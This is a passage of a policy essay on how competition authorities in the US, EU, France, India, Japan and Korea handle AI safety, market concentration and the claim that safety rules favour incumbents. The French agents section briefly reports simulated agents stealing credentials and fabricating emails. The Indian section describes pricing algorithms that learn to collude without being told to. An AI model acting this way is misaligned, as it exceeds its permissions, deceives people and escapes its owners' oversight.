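Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became chairman a few days later, supported publishing the report but objected to its chapter on areas to watch. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that chapter or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He had a point, since the staff had said they were making no finding on competition.

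He was still worried about concentration, however. He thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to make sure they did not blunt that challenge by controlling AI innovators. He was equally worried that hasty regulation would stifle the industry or drive it abroad. His statement does not mention safety, but in a footnote he quotes his earlier warning that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" would entrench the incumbents. He also quotes his dissent in a 2024 case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In that dissent, he had urged the FTC to give the AI industry room to develop.

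His Republican colleague Melissa Holyoak joined the dissent but raised a different concern, about censorship. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, noted that some AI and cloud companies had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop or deploy AI. She wanted to know whether contracts between such companies might turn these commitments into terms that restrict free speech. The commitments presumably include those of July 2023, which the CMA had described in its page on safety. Holyoak did not call them safety commitments or accuse the companies of using them against competitors.

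### From "areas to watch" to "a blessing"

Lawyers disagreed about what would follow. Soon after the report, Squire Patton Boggs read the two statements as a sign that the new administration would look at AI more closely. By August, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain. Gizmodo reported that the FTC had removed Khan-era posts on AI from its website, having already deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025. It removed the AI posts even though the new administration had itself adopted the phrase "open weights". According to the law firm Proskauer, the FTC continued to bring cases in the first half of 2026 but took a more restrained view of its authority.

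Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, which advises the president, gave the clearest statement of the new view on 26 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), he said concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now". He counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and called it a blessing that they overtook one another on some benchmark every week. He thought antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening.

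A market of five firms is highly concentrated under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, to which the FTC staff report refers. The guidelines apply that label to any market that scores above 1,800 on a measure that adds up squared market shares. Five equal firms would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and unequal shares would raise the score. Baasch could fairly reply that a static score misses how often the lead changes hands. Frequent changes of leader are evidence of rivalry among the five labs, but they are little evidence of whether a sixth could enter. At least one company in the FTC's study believed that only a small number of firms could surpass the best models of the time.

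Baasch and Khan were also looking at different parts of the industry. Khan's FTC asked who controlled the chips, cloud services and engineers, while Baasch counted the labs that use them. Five labs can compete fiercely and still depend on three cloud companies, so the change of view does not mean the earlier findings were wrong.

People worried about catastrophic risk see a problem in the competition Baasch welcomes, because labs that overtake each other every week may have little time to test their models. Supporters of the safety argument for concentration would see the same evidence as a reason to have fewer labs. None of the American officials quoted here has made that argument. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how much to worry about the partnerships, but both wanted AI developers to be able to challenge the big technology companies.

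By September 2026 some of those challengers had also become suspect. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported Ferguson's personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked the week before for permission to coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* said he doubted the companies' sincerity. In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

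This is the clearest case of American officials treating safety as a possible pretext. Their suspicion is reasonable, because costly rules can keep newcomers out and an exemption can let established labs stop competing. But a lab that sincerely feared a catastrophe might also ask for such rules and an exemption, so officials can't infer a lab's motive from the request alone.

The FTC has meanwhile approached the labs through consumer protection. On 30 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the agency would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before. In a consumer protection case, the FTC can examine how a lab's products affect people without deciding how many labs there should be.

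## What do the European Commission and the French authority say about safety?

The European Union regulates AI safety under the AI Act, while different officials enforce competition law and help apply the Digital Markets Act. A 2024 study by the European Commission's competition staff mentions AI safety only once. France's Autorité de la concurrence has written more about it, often because a safety rule or a security claim could help large companies keep smaller ones out of the market.

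### Separate laws, separate offices

In January 2024 the Commission set up the AI Office to supervise general-purpose AI models, a category in the AI Act that roughly corresponds to foundation models. The office belongs to the Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology (Munch, 2024, *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*), which is separate from the competition department, DG Competition. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* does not change the functions of other departments.

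The AI Office is responsible for the work related to catastrophic harm. According to the news site Verdict, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to manage risks such as large-scale harm and misuse involving cyberattacks or biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear material. Under *Recital 162* of the Act, the office should be able to investigate developers on its own initiative and receive complaints about them from businesses that build on their models.

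This gives competition officials in Brussels a better excuse for leaving out catastrophic risk than the CMA had. The CMA left the wider dangers to a government that still had no law on them three years later, whereas DG Competition has colleagues with legal powers over them. But some questions fall under both laws. If a lab offered a model skilled at hacking only to a few large companies, DG Competition might consider this an abuse of dominance while the AI Office considered it a sensible precaution, and both views could have merit.

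The AI Office's founding decision requires it to set up forums where model providers can advance best practices and contribute to codes of conduct, but "in line with applicable competition rules", according to the text in AALEP's *The European Artificial Intelligence Office*. Labs can therefore meet to discuss safety at the Office's invitation, but competition law still applies to them.

### The Commission's brief of September 2024

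The main text on the competition side is *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (2024), a 13-page policy brief by three DG Competition officials, Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori. It carries a notice that its views are not necessarily the Commission's. The brief draws on about 120 contributions on generative AI, most from companies or business representatives, and on a workshop, interviews and DG Competition's ongoing investigations. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024), the consultation was meant to help citizens and businesses enjoy the benefits of these technologies for prices and innovation. A consultation with that aim and mostly business respondents was unlikely to produce much evidence about catastrophes.

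Kowalski and colleagues found possible bottlenecks in data, chips, computing capacity and skilled people. The waiting time for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, had fallen from nearly a year to three or four months, but each chip reportedly cost $30,000 to $40,000. Developers need thousands of them, and 10,000 would cost $300 million to $400 million at those prices.

The officials then listed five theories of harm, meaning accounts of how a practice could damage competition:

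- Large digital companies might deny rivals computing power, data or talent, or reserve them for a favoured partner.
- Companies with powerful foundation models might distort competition among applications, for example by tying a model to their own search engine.
- Agreements between competitors might reduce the pressure they put on each other, or let them exchange commercially sensitive information.
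- A company active at several layers might squeeze its rivals' margins. If it sold them a model for $9 per customer and its own finished product for $10, they would have $1 left for all their other costs.
- Companies might buy young rivals in order to eliminate them.

The theory about agreements between competitors could apply to cooperation on safety, since a lab that warns others about a dangerous model can also reveal its next product. Kowalski and colleagues did not discuss this kind of information sharing.

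Kowalski and colleagues did discuss benefits that could count in an agreement's favour. EU law can permit an agreement that restricts competition if, among other conditions, it brings improvements that consumers share in. The brief gives three examples of gains from partnerships: combining skills to make a new or better product, spreading expertise, and reducing costs or dependence when an input is scarce. Preventing accidents or misuse is not among them, but these are only examples, so the omission is not a rejection. Two labs that jointly developed a test for dangerous abilities could argue that they were combining their skills. But Kowalski and colleagues had in mind a product that would otherwise not exist, and a safety test may instead keep a product off the market.

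The officials mentioned AI safety only once, in the introduction, where they wrote that other kinds of regulation, "such as, for instance, AI safety, data and copyright law", could affect how competition develops. They promised to return to some of these, and later discussed data and copyright but not safety.

Even the AI Act comes up mainly because of copyright. Kowalski and colleagues approved of its requirement that every provider of general-purpose models in the EU comply with copyright law, since no provider should gain an advantage from lower standards. The same reasoning would apply to safety, because a developer can't undercut a more careful rival by leaving out a costly safeguard that the law requires of both. The officials did not make this argument, although it is probably the best reason to think safety rules can protect fair competition.

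The brief also supported open models without reservation, listing them among the factors that lower barriers to entry and suggesting that public authorities might promote them. It did not mention misuse. Its section on virtual worlds (immersive 3D environments) reported the view that closed systems can offer better security, and added that striking the right balance was considered crucial. The brief did not apply this caution to foundation models, where a security failure could do far more damage.

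### France looks at the inputs

Kowalski and colleagues repeatedly cite Opinion 24-A-05, which the French authority issued on 28 June 2024. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Generative artificial intelligence* describes an inquiry that gathered views from around 40 parties and 10 associations. The inquiry concentrated on the upstream part of the industry, where companies design and train models, and only touched on businesses that deal with consumers.

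In its official summary, the Autorité de la concurrence found that the need for computing power, data and skilled people creates high barriers to entry. FTC staff had named the same inputs a year earlier. Developers also need a great deal of money. Investment in the sector rose six-fold between 2022 and 2023, to more than €20 billion. The largest digital companies have advantages that others can't easily copy. They buy chips in bulk or design their own, and Google can train its models on YouTube and pay Reddit $60 million a year for data.

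Some developments were lowering the barriers. Researchers can use public supercomputers for free if they publish their work, which is how a French university team trained CroissantLLM. New techniques also reduce the computing power a task needs. But the Autorité was less hopeful about open-weight models than the Commission's staff were. It thought that publishing the weights could help competition in fine-tuning and inference, but would do "little or nothing" for a company that wants to train its own foundation model. If that is right, open weights mostly let more people use and alter a powerful model, which would concern someone worried about misuse. They would add few developers at the frontier, which would matter more to someone worried about a race between labs.

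Most of the recommendations rely on existing law. The Autorité asked the Commission to consider designating companies as gatekeepers for their "model-as-a-service" platforms, the cloud marketplaces where customers choose among models. It wanted the French consumer and competition directorate to watch the large cloud credits that tie start-ups to one supplier. It supported building more public supercomputers, which private companies could use for a fee. It also supported more transparency about minority investments by large companies, and encouraged rights holders to set different prices for different uses of their data.

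### Keeping the AI Act from helping the largest firms

The Autorité also made a recommendation about the safety law itself, the AI Act. It asked the AI Office, and the French authority that would apply the Act, to make sure that the Act does not hinder the emergence or growth of smaller operators and that the largest ones do not "misuse the text to their advantage".

The summary does not explain what such misuse would look like. A large developer might lobby for expensive tests that it already runs, or cite the Act as a reason for refusing a competitor access. The second possibility resembles a complaint that several stakeholders made to the Autorité, that major companies restricted access to their users' data by abusing "security concerns" or legal rules such as those on data protection. The summary does not name the stakeholders, some of whom may simply have wanted the data, and it gives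 no example of a false security reason. The complaint is therefore weak evidence that companies use safety as a pretext. But the summary does show that the French authority was considering the possibility two years before the chairman of the FTC told people to be suspicious of AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions.

The Autorité wanted the people who apply the safety law to protect competition, but its summary contains no request that competition authorities consider safety when they open a market or judge an agreement. The AI Office's founding decision has the same bias, since it makes cooperation on safety subject to competition rules. The Autorité's emphasis is understandable for a competition authority, and a badly written safety rule can keep newcomers out. But someone also has to ask whether a measure that helps newcomers makes a dangerous model easier to get.

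EU lawmakers have answered part of that question for open models. The Autorité noted that the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties for large generative models exempt free and open-source ones unless they present a systemic risk. The CMA had described the same conflict between safety and contestability in 2023 and left it for future regulation.

The AI Office's early experience also gives a reason to doubt that a few large companies are easier to supervise than many small ones, which is an assumption behind the safety argument for concentration. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported an official's remark that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones had hesitated to share information, including a mandatory summary of their training data. The larger companies may be able to resist supervision, though the remark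 was one official's impression, from a time when the office could not yet enforce these rules.

### The 84 per cent

In July 2026, the French Autorité de la concurrence turned to the consumer end of the industry with its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). The opinion defines an agent as an AI assistant that can set goals, plan actions, coordinate other agents and act on outside systems, but for convenience it also calls ordinary chatbots agents. It does not cover the relationship between agents and search engines.

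OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of this sector worldwide in May 2026. The figure comes from the data firm Sensor Tower, via an article on the French news site 01net, and the Autorité does not say whether it measures users, visits, revenue or something else. If the three companies had equal shares of 28 per cent, the squares of their shares alone would add up to 3 × 28² = 2,352, well above the 1,800-point mark in the US merger guidelines. Unequal shares would give a higher total.

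The choice of measure can considerably change how large a developer appears. OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026, and Google claimed more than 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May. These figures aren't comparable, because a person who opens an app once a month counts in every monthly total but in only about one weekly total out of four. In 2024, Kowalski and colleagues suggested possible measures including users, processed tokens and downloads, because revenue was a poor guide while many models earned little. None of these measures would count frontier developers. The search agent Perplexity, for example, uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a share based on visitors would credit Perplexity with answers that another company's model produced.

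The Autorité also asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 shopping questions and 200 follow-ups to see which sources they relied on, and cautioned that the results had no statistical significance.

### Easy to enter, hard to grow

The Autorité found that launching an agent is much easier than training a foundation model, because a newcomer can use another company's model. Amazon's marketplace offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200. Even Apple and Amazon, which could afford to train their own, use models from other companies. But the newcomer then depends on its supplier, which may also be a competitor. A supplier that provides the model through an interface can raise the price or change the model. Its terms may also forbid customers from using the model's output to develop a competing model.

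In the table, the last column adds a safety consideration to the French comparison.

| How the agent's maker gets a model | Main obstacle | Dependence on a model supplier | Can the model's developer monitor or stop harmful use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own | Chips, data, engineers and money | Little | Yes, if it keeps the parameters private |
| Pays for access through an interface | Adapting the model to a particular use | Greatest | To a large extent |
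| Downloads an open-weight model | Technical skill and computing power | Less | Hardly, once others have copies |

The arrangement that makes a newcomer most dependent on a developer also gives that developer the most control over misuse. A ban on using a model's output to train another model also affects both competition and safety. The Autorité correctly treated such a ban as a limit on the customer's freedom to innovate. The ban may also stop someone from copying a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, though a developer could easily use that as an excuse to protect its lead.

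Companies that offer AI agents find it harder to grow than to enter the market. An agent needs many users, and established companies can put theirs in products that people already have. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners use. Meta AI is available within WhatsApp, which has three billion users worldwide, and in June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to competing assistants for the time being. A large user base also generates data for improving the product. Costs rise with use, particularly for agents. According to a study that the Autorité cites, an answer cost 4 cents in 2023, and having an agent organise a complex task costs an average of $1.20 in 2026.

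These barriers are not absolute, since OpenAI and Anthropic became leaders without controlling the whole chain. Many people use several agents at once, and the Autorité saw no direct network effects like those of social media, where each user makes the service more useful to the others. Switching completely is harder because users may lose past conversations and saved instructions. Some companies also face long contracts and security approvals, so even a reasonable security check can protect the supplier that has already passed it from competition.

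The ease of entry matters less for catastrophic risk than it may appear. A hundred new legal assistants built on Claude would give lawyers more choice, but they would not add a frontier developer, intensify the race to build more capable models, or make society less dependent on the few companies that supply those models.

### Is an autonomous agent a safety problem?

The Autorité made six recommendations:

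1. Apply existing rules fully, use guidelines or consultation before new legislation, and legislate at EU level if necessary.
2. Watch large companies' investments in rival agents and their partnerships with them, people's freedom to choose an agent other than the default, and the criteria by which agents rank products.
3. Secure fair access to the channels that distribute agents, including cloud marketplaces for models.
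4. Help users compare agents, and have public bodies test them and coordinate their work.
5. Make it easier for agents to work with other companies' services, and for users to move their data between agents.
6. Keep the technical standards for shopping by agent open, so that no dominant company controls them.

In the summary of its opinion, the Autorité treats agents' autonomy mostly as a question of gatekeeping. An agent that chooses a product, finds a seller and pays for it could decide which shops people see. The Autorité worried that one company might control the technical standards, that an agent's stored knowledge of its user would make it harder to switch to another, and that purchases would become less transparent. It also mentioned collusion between algorithms. These concerns were about the future, because no agent in France could yet complete a whole purchase on its own.

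The risks the French authority lists under automation do not include agents that exceed their permissions or help with a cyberattack. Four months earlier, a paper from the UK forum to which the CMA belongs had described simulated agents stealing credentials and fabricating emails. The French authority's role explains part of the difference. A speaker for the authority told the Assemblée nationale that its power to issue opinions lets it look at economic developments more broadly while keeping its "prisme d'analyse concurrentielle", or competition lens.

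The AI Act was supposed to cover the rest. The Autorité observed that the Act does not explicitly mention agents, but that they could count as AI systems under its definition. It expected all of the Act's provisions to apply from 2 August 2026. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that an amending regulation has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems and given the AI Office new enforcement powers. Competition officials who leave safety to the Act are therefore relying on a law that does not yet apply in full.

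The Autorité recommends that shopping standards be as open as "sécurité" and "fiabilité" (security and reliability) allow. It probably had fraud and faulty payments in mind, but it accepted that security can limit openness. As summarised, its recommendation on making agents work with other companies' services has no such condition, although an agent with access to someone's email or files could do more damage than one that reads a shop's catalogue.

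### When a dangerous model becomes a supply risk

The French authority came closest to discussing catastrophic risk in its profile of Anthropic. It wrote that the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were considered too effective at finding, and potentially exploiting, software vulnerabilities, and that a limited consortium of companies and organisations had received access through Project Glasswing. The authority reported this safety argument for restricting access without assessing whether it was sound or whether the consortium's members were selected fairly.

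The Autorité paid more attention to what the US government did next. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered that non-Americans lose access to both models, and it lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. The Autorité discussed the order in its chapter on barriers to entry, as evidence that a business built on an American model could lose access without warning. It quoted a Commission vice-president's view that Europe should not depend too much on one company or on foreign countries for critical technology. That concern is legitimate, but it doesn't settle whether the models were dangerous enough to justify restricting them, and for whom.

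Open-weight models would reduce the dependence. Every major model that the French authority listed as available from the French cloud provider OVH on 1 June 2026 was open-weight. A company that has downloaded such a model can keep running it regardless of what the US government decides, although the authority doubted that open-weight models would stay competitive in the long run. If one became as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, French businesses would have secure access to it, but its developer could not take it back from criminals who had downloaded it.

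## What do the Indian, Japanese and Korean studies say about safety?

India, Japan and Korea depend heavily on foreign chips, cloud services and models. In their studies of generative AI, the three countries' competition authorities mainly asked whether local companies could get these on fair terms. They hardly discussed catastrophic harm, although the Indian and Japanese authorities briefly mentioned AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Indian study is the broadest of the three and includes a new proposal that companies audit their own AI systems for breaches of competition law.

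### Who took part in the Indian study

The Competition Commission of India's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition* came out on 6 October 2025. The Management Development Institute, a business school in Gurgaon, near Delhi, did the research for the commission (CCI). A notice at the front says the CCI takes no responsibility for the accuracy of the data or the conclusions drawn from it.

The researchers combined published statistics with surveys, interviews and group discussions. They heard from 106 respondents: 50 developers and researchers, 30 companies that use AI, 11 experts in competition law and policy, five suppliers of inputs such as chips and cloud services, five AI platforms, four investors and one industry association. The list has no category for people who study the dangers of AI, though some of the 50 developers and researchers may.

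Many of the study's percentages are based on few answers. For example, 37 per cent of start-ups named AI-assisted collusion as a concern, 32 per cent named price discrimination and 22 per cent named barriers to entry. These figures are consistent with a sample of 41, in which case 37 per cent is 15 companies. The start-ups were also reporting fears, which are weaker evidence than cases they had seen.

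### A country that mostly builds on other people's models

The CCI divides the industry into eight layers: data, computing infrastructure, development tools, foundation models, the adaptation of models to particular tasks, deployment, user interaction, and "governance and orchestration". The last layer, where frontier risk management would seem to belong, includes ethical reviews and monitoring, but much of it is about making a company's AI work with its stock-control and customer software. The CCI's one example of safety work in that layer is a start-up that sells a testing suite for AI products.

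About 67 per cent of the Indian start-ups in the survey mainly build applications, and only 3 per cent work on foundation models. Around 80 per cent of India's own language models are built on top of existing ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 65 per cent of the Indian cloud market.

Start-ups most often named getting enough good data as a barrier to entry (68 per cent), followed by the cost of cloud services and the shortage of skilled people (61 per cent each). The CCI worries that exclusive partnerships could cut competitors off from such inputs, and that even non-exclusive ones can tie a company to its supplier because switching is expensive. It took some of its points about mergers from a 2024 discussion paper by Canada's Competition Bureau.

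The companies that use AI were more optimistic. About 62 per cent said AI had made their industry easier to enter, and 55 per cent thought it reduced concentration there. Both groups could be right, because a shop can use a chatbot to compete with a larger one while both shops depend on the same American cloud company.

That dependence can also make a safety measure look like an abuse. The CCI points out that when a supplier changes its underlying technology, an Indian start-up may have to rewrite its whole product. The supplier might make such a change to remove a dangerous ability or to hurt a rival, and the start-up's costs would be the same either way.

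### Software that learns to keep prices high

The CCI writes most fully about algorithmic collusion and distinguishes four kinds of pricing software. Monitoring algorithms track competitors' prices to help them carry out an agreement they have already made. Parallel algorithms come from one supplier that serves many competitors, so prices may move together. Signalling algorithms react to market conditions according to a statistical model. Self-learning algorithms try out prices and gradually favour the more profitable ones, which can lead them to collude without being instructed to.

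Suppose two shops each earn $50 a week when both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $70 in the first week, but then its rival cuts its price too and both earn $30 a week. Over three weeks, the shop that undercuts earns $70 + $30 + $30 = $130, but it would have earned $150 by keeping its price high. Software designed to maximize profit over time can learn by trial and error to keep the price high. If the software in both shops learns this, customers pay the high price even though the owners have never spoken to each other.

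The CCI cites research by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which simple learning algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level, and by Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that margins rose when German petrol stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The German study is better evidence of a practical problem because Calvano and colleagues used an artificial market.

This part of the study is closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. The owner gives the software a goal, and the software reaches it in a way the owner did not choose and may not be able to detect. The CCI adds that such systems are often black boxes whose output even their developers may struggle to understand. The CCI is discussing prices, but this would be just as worrying in a system that could break into computers.

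Since a 2023 amendment, Indian law can hold a company liable along with the competitors it helps to collude, even if it is in a different business. The Competition Commission of India has in mind AI platforms that act as the hub of a cartel. The provision might also apply to an industry body through which rival labs agreed to hold back their models.

### What the CCI means by "risk"

In its chapter on competition, the CCI uses "risk" for things like collusion, price discrimination and dependence on outside suppliers. The chapter covers partnerships as a way to obtain data, technology or computing power, and discusses when they might shut out competitors. It does not discuss rival labs exchanging test results or slowing down together, so it takes no position on the safety argument for cooperation.

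The CCI mentions wider dangers mostly in its survey of foreign laws. It describes the four levels of risk in the EU's AI Act, but leaves out the extra duties for developers of the most advanced models. It lists the three competition risks that the UK's CMA named in 2024, but not the CMA's admission that competition might lead to too little spending on safety. In the part on Australia, it notes that an existing cybercrime law could apply to AI-powered malware and large-scale cyberattacks, without asking whether competition between developers makes such attacks more likely.

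The CCI also notes that India plans an AI Safety Institute under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to support the industry. The CCI could reasonably leave questions about dangerous abilities to that institute. But the institute would still need advice on whether Indian competition law allows labs to share what they find.

The CCI compares open and closed models only briefly, from a buyer's point of view. It considers open models transparent and cheap, and says that closed models offer better security, reliability and customer support. It does not mention that criminals can also download an open model. About 76 per cent of the start-ups use open-source technologies, but it is unclear how many rely on open-weight models, because the CCI's examples of open-source technology include programming tools such as Google's TensorFlow.

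### Can a company audit itself for collusion?

The CCI encourages companies to audit their AI systems but does not require it. According to the law firm Economic Laws Practice (2025), the CCI wants companies to document how these systems make decisions, periodically review their output for unintended collusion, and check prices for unintended discrimination. The CCI provides a guidance note with checklists.

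Self-audit makes practical sense because a company can inspect its own code and data at any time, whereas the CCI would usually have to open an investigation first. The CCI's digital markets division had a core team of seven, according to Economic Laws Practice, so it could not have inspected many systems itself. Good records would also help if the CCI investigated later.

A company that voluntarily audits its pricing software has little reason to look hard for collusion, because software that keeps prices high is profitable and finding the collusion would create evidence against the company. Even an honest audit can miss it, because this kind of collusion comes from how several algorithms respond to each other. Each one, inspected alone, may seem only to match a competitor's price. To test them together, the competitors would have to share their pricing software, which could itself help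 them collude.

Frontier developers face a different version of the problem when they test their own models for dangerous abilities. Self-testing is technically easier in this case, because a lab can find out whether its model helps people build weapons without seeing anyone else's model. But the lab still has an incentive not to test too thoroughly, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the lab. The checks that Economic Laws Practice lists are for prices and business decisions, so they would not reveal such abilities.

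Most of the other remedies are also mild. The CCI encourages companies to tell people how they use AI, and plans a conference, workshops, a think tank and more technical training for its staff. It also recommends that the government make computing power and data easier to get. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103 billion rupees (10,300 crore) over five years for this and other purposes. Public computing power has one safety advantage, which is that it helps newcomers without forcing a lab to open a dangerous model. It could also help someone train a dangerous model, but that is a distant prospect when so few Indian start-ups build foundation models.

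Economic Laws Practice finds the proposal for public data repositories vague. The CCI wants them to contain high-quality, non-personal data. But the data that start-ups lack often belongs to large companies, and it is unclear how the government could include it without new legislation. The firm also complains that the CCI overlooked barriers the government creates, such as restrictions on importing hardware.

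### Is the light touch out of date?

Abhineet Nayyar of the Indian non-profit IT for Change argues that the CCI found a concentrated market but proposed remedies too weak to change it. He says the CCI relies on an old idea of consumer welfare that gives too much weight to prices, and acts only after harm has occurred. He thinks this approach fails in digital markets for three reasons. An early leader can sell at a loss until it has locked in its users. It can then expand cheaply into neighbouring markets, for instance by bundling. And when it buys possible rivals, the purchases often look lawful under conventional tests.

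Nayyar wants India to revive its draft Digital Competition Bill of 2024, which would impose duties on large digital companies in advance, much as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. The government had still not introduced it in Parliament when he wrote. His criticism of the CCI's remedies is stronger than his criticism of its analysis, because the CCI does discuss lock-in, unequal bargaining power and control of data. He also says Nvidia has 88 per cent of the Indian market for graphics chips, but the CCI's chart gives this as a global figure.

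Economic Laws Practice welcomes the CCI's restraint because it gives a young industry room to develop. The firm advises businesses, so its support is unsurprising, but India's small share of the market is another argument for restraint. By the CCI's figures, India accounted for about $6 billion of the $186 billion world AI market in 2024, or roughly 3 per cent. A foreign developer might launch late in India, or not at all, if complying with a special Indian rule cost more than the developer could earn there. Indian application companies would then lose access to the models they build on.

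That argument is good against costly rules for all AI suppliers, but weaker against duties that apply only to the largest platforms, which would not want to give up their other business in India. A country that buys its models from a few suppliers may also need early protection, since Indian start-ups could be too dependent to switch by the time the CCI has proved an abuse. On balance, Nayyar has the better case on cloud services, where a few suppliers are already well established, but the case for waiting is stronger for foundation models, where the leaders change more often.

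Neither side of this debate raises catastrophic risk. The draft bill would give India more power over how large companies treat their customers and rivals, which is separate from whether their models are safe.

### Japan and Korea

The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) published a discussion paper in October 2024, received 712 comments, interviewed roughly 50 companies and other parties, and published its report in June 2025. In its note for the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the JFTC begins with the risks of generative AI, including copyright infringement, false information and "its potential use in cyberattacks". It treats these separately from risks "from a competition policy perspective", such as poor access to computing power, and does not return to cyberattacks in its analysis.

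The discussion paper raised five competition issues:

- access to inputs
- companies that favour their own products
- tying, where a company makes customers take its AI model along with another service
- algorithms that lead competitors to similar prices
- partnerships that lock up skilled people

After the consultation, the JFTC concentrated on access and tying, as Clifford Chance's *JFTC Publishes Interim Report on Generative AI, Identifying Potential Antitrust Issues* (2025) also notes. Nobody had reported a specific case of a company restricting access to chips, and Nvidia's chips had become easier to get. But the JFTC warned that a company with a strong position in computing power, data or skilled people might break the law if it restricted access in a way that shut out competitors. In its note, the JFTC does not say whether a danger to the public could justify a restriction, such as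 a lab's refusal to sell Japanese security firms a model skilled at hacking.

The JFTC also considered where local companies could compete. There is less Japanese text than English text to train on, but domestic developers may be able to build better Japanese models than the foreign leaders. In its latest survey, the JFTC raised concerns about AI built into smartphone operating systems and the licensing practices of dominant cloud companies, according to *Big Tech generative AI practices emerge as antitrust concerns, Japan study finds* (Sakamaki, 2026).

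The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) published its report in December 2024 after surveying some 50 companies (Lee, 2024, *KFTC flags AI competition concerns, plans deeper dive into data, partnerships*). Korea has more of the industry at home. Large conglomerates take part in AI infrastructure and development. Naver and KT sell cloud services, and start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design AI chips, but foreign companies lead in both markets.

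The KFTC's two main concerns about infrastructure in its note to the OECD are that powerful companies might restrict access to inputs and that mergers or partnerships might strengthen them further. The KFTC wants to watch how Nvidia allocates its chips among customers. It also observes that some partnerships have much the same effect as a merger, although the law does not treat them as one. The note's summary of the KFTC's report does not mention catastrophic harm or cooperation between labs on safety. The report does deal with harm to consumers, and The Asia Business Daily's *Government Reviews Possibility of AI Data Collection Restrictions* says the KFTC was considering legal limits on how AI companies collect data.

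### Do buyers and builders ask different questions?

A country's place in the market clearly affects what its authority asks about access. The US FTC could demand the contracts between American labs and their cloud partners, and wanted to know who influenced whom. India's CCI asked start-ups whether they could afford cloud services. Korea is in between. Its companies buy from the foreign leaders and also try to compete with them, so its authority is interested both in supplies and in whether local chip and cloud firms can catch up.

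Buyers also have less control over the number of frontier developers. If two American labs wanted to merge, the CCI could object, but American authorities would probably make the main decision. The safety argument for concentration therefore has less practical importance in Delhi than in Washington. Buyers still have some influence, though. In March 2025 the KFTC allowed the chip-design software company Synopsys to take over Ansys only if the two American companies sold parts of their businesses. It had worked closely with the authorities in the US, the EU and the UK.

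A country's place in the market explains much less about why these studies are silent on catastrophic risk, because the FTC, in the country that builds most of the leading models, also said almost nothing about it. The division of work between public bodies is a better explanation. These authorities, like those in Paris and Brussels, enforce competition law and expect other bodies to deal with dangerous models.

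Countries that buy AI arguably have more reason to care about safety than countries that build it. India has about 3 per cent of the AI market but more than a sixth of the world's people, so if a catastrophe harmed people everywhere, India's share of the harm could be several times its share of the industry's revenue. A joint slowdown by foreign labs would delay the models that India's start-ups depend on, but it would also lower a risk that its people share. An Indian official would need to weigh both effects. The CCI's study gives careful figures on who can afford cloud services, but it covers only the first effect.

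## Do safety rules protect incumbents?

The UK's CMA warned that burdensome safety rules could become a barrier to entry, and the French authority feared that the largest companies would misuse the AI Act. Some competitors of the leading labs go further and say the labs ask for regulation to keep others out. The worry is reasonable in principle, but the EU and California exempt most small developers from the most expensive duties.

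### The argument from fixed costs

The argument has four steps:

1. Safety duties cost money. A developer has to test its models, write reports, guard the parameters and hire people who can do all this.
2. Much of the cost is fixed. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon costs about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.
3. A fixed cost weighs more on a small firm, which has less revenue to pay it from.
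4. Some small firms therefore never enter the market, and the established ones face less competition.

If safety duties cost every developer $5 million a year, they would take 0.05 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion, but 20 per cent from one that earns $25 million. They would also raise the price a new entrant must charge to break even, by $5 a year per customer if it expects a million customers and by $500 if it expects 10,000.

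The first three steps are hard to dispute, although some costs, such as monitoring how customers use a model, grow with the business. The fourth is weaker. If a company needs $1 billion for chips and engineers before it can compete at the frontier, another $5 million is unlikely to deter it, but that amount could stop a company that planned to spend $10 million on a modest model. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that cover cheap models, which are usually less dangerous.

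Rules can also save small firms money. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* summarises a panel discussion in which one speaker said that open, shared standards let smaller firms manage risk without building systems of their own.

Even a rule that does reduce entry may be worth having if it prevents more harm to outsiders than it costs.

### Whom do the EU and California rules catch?

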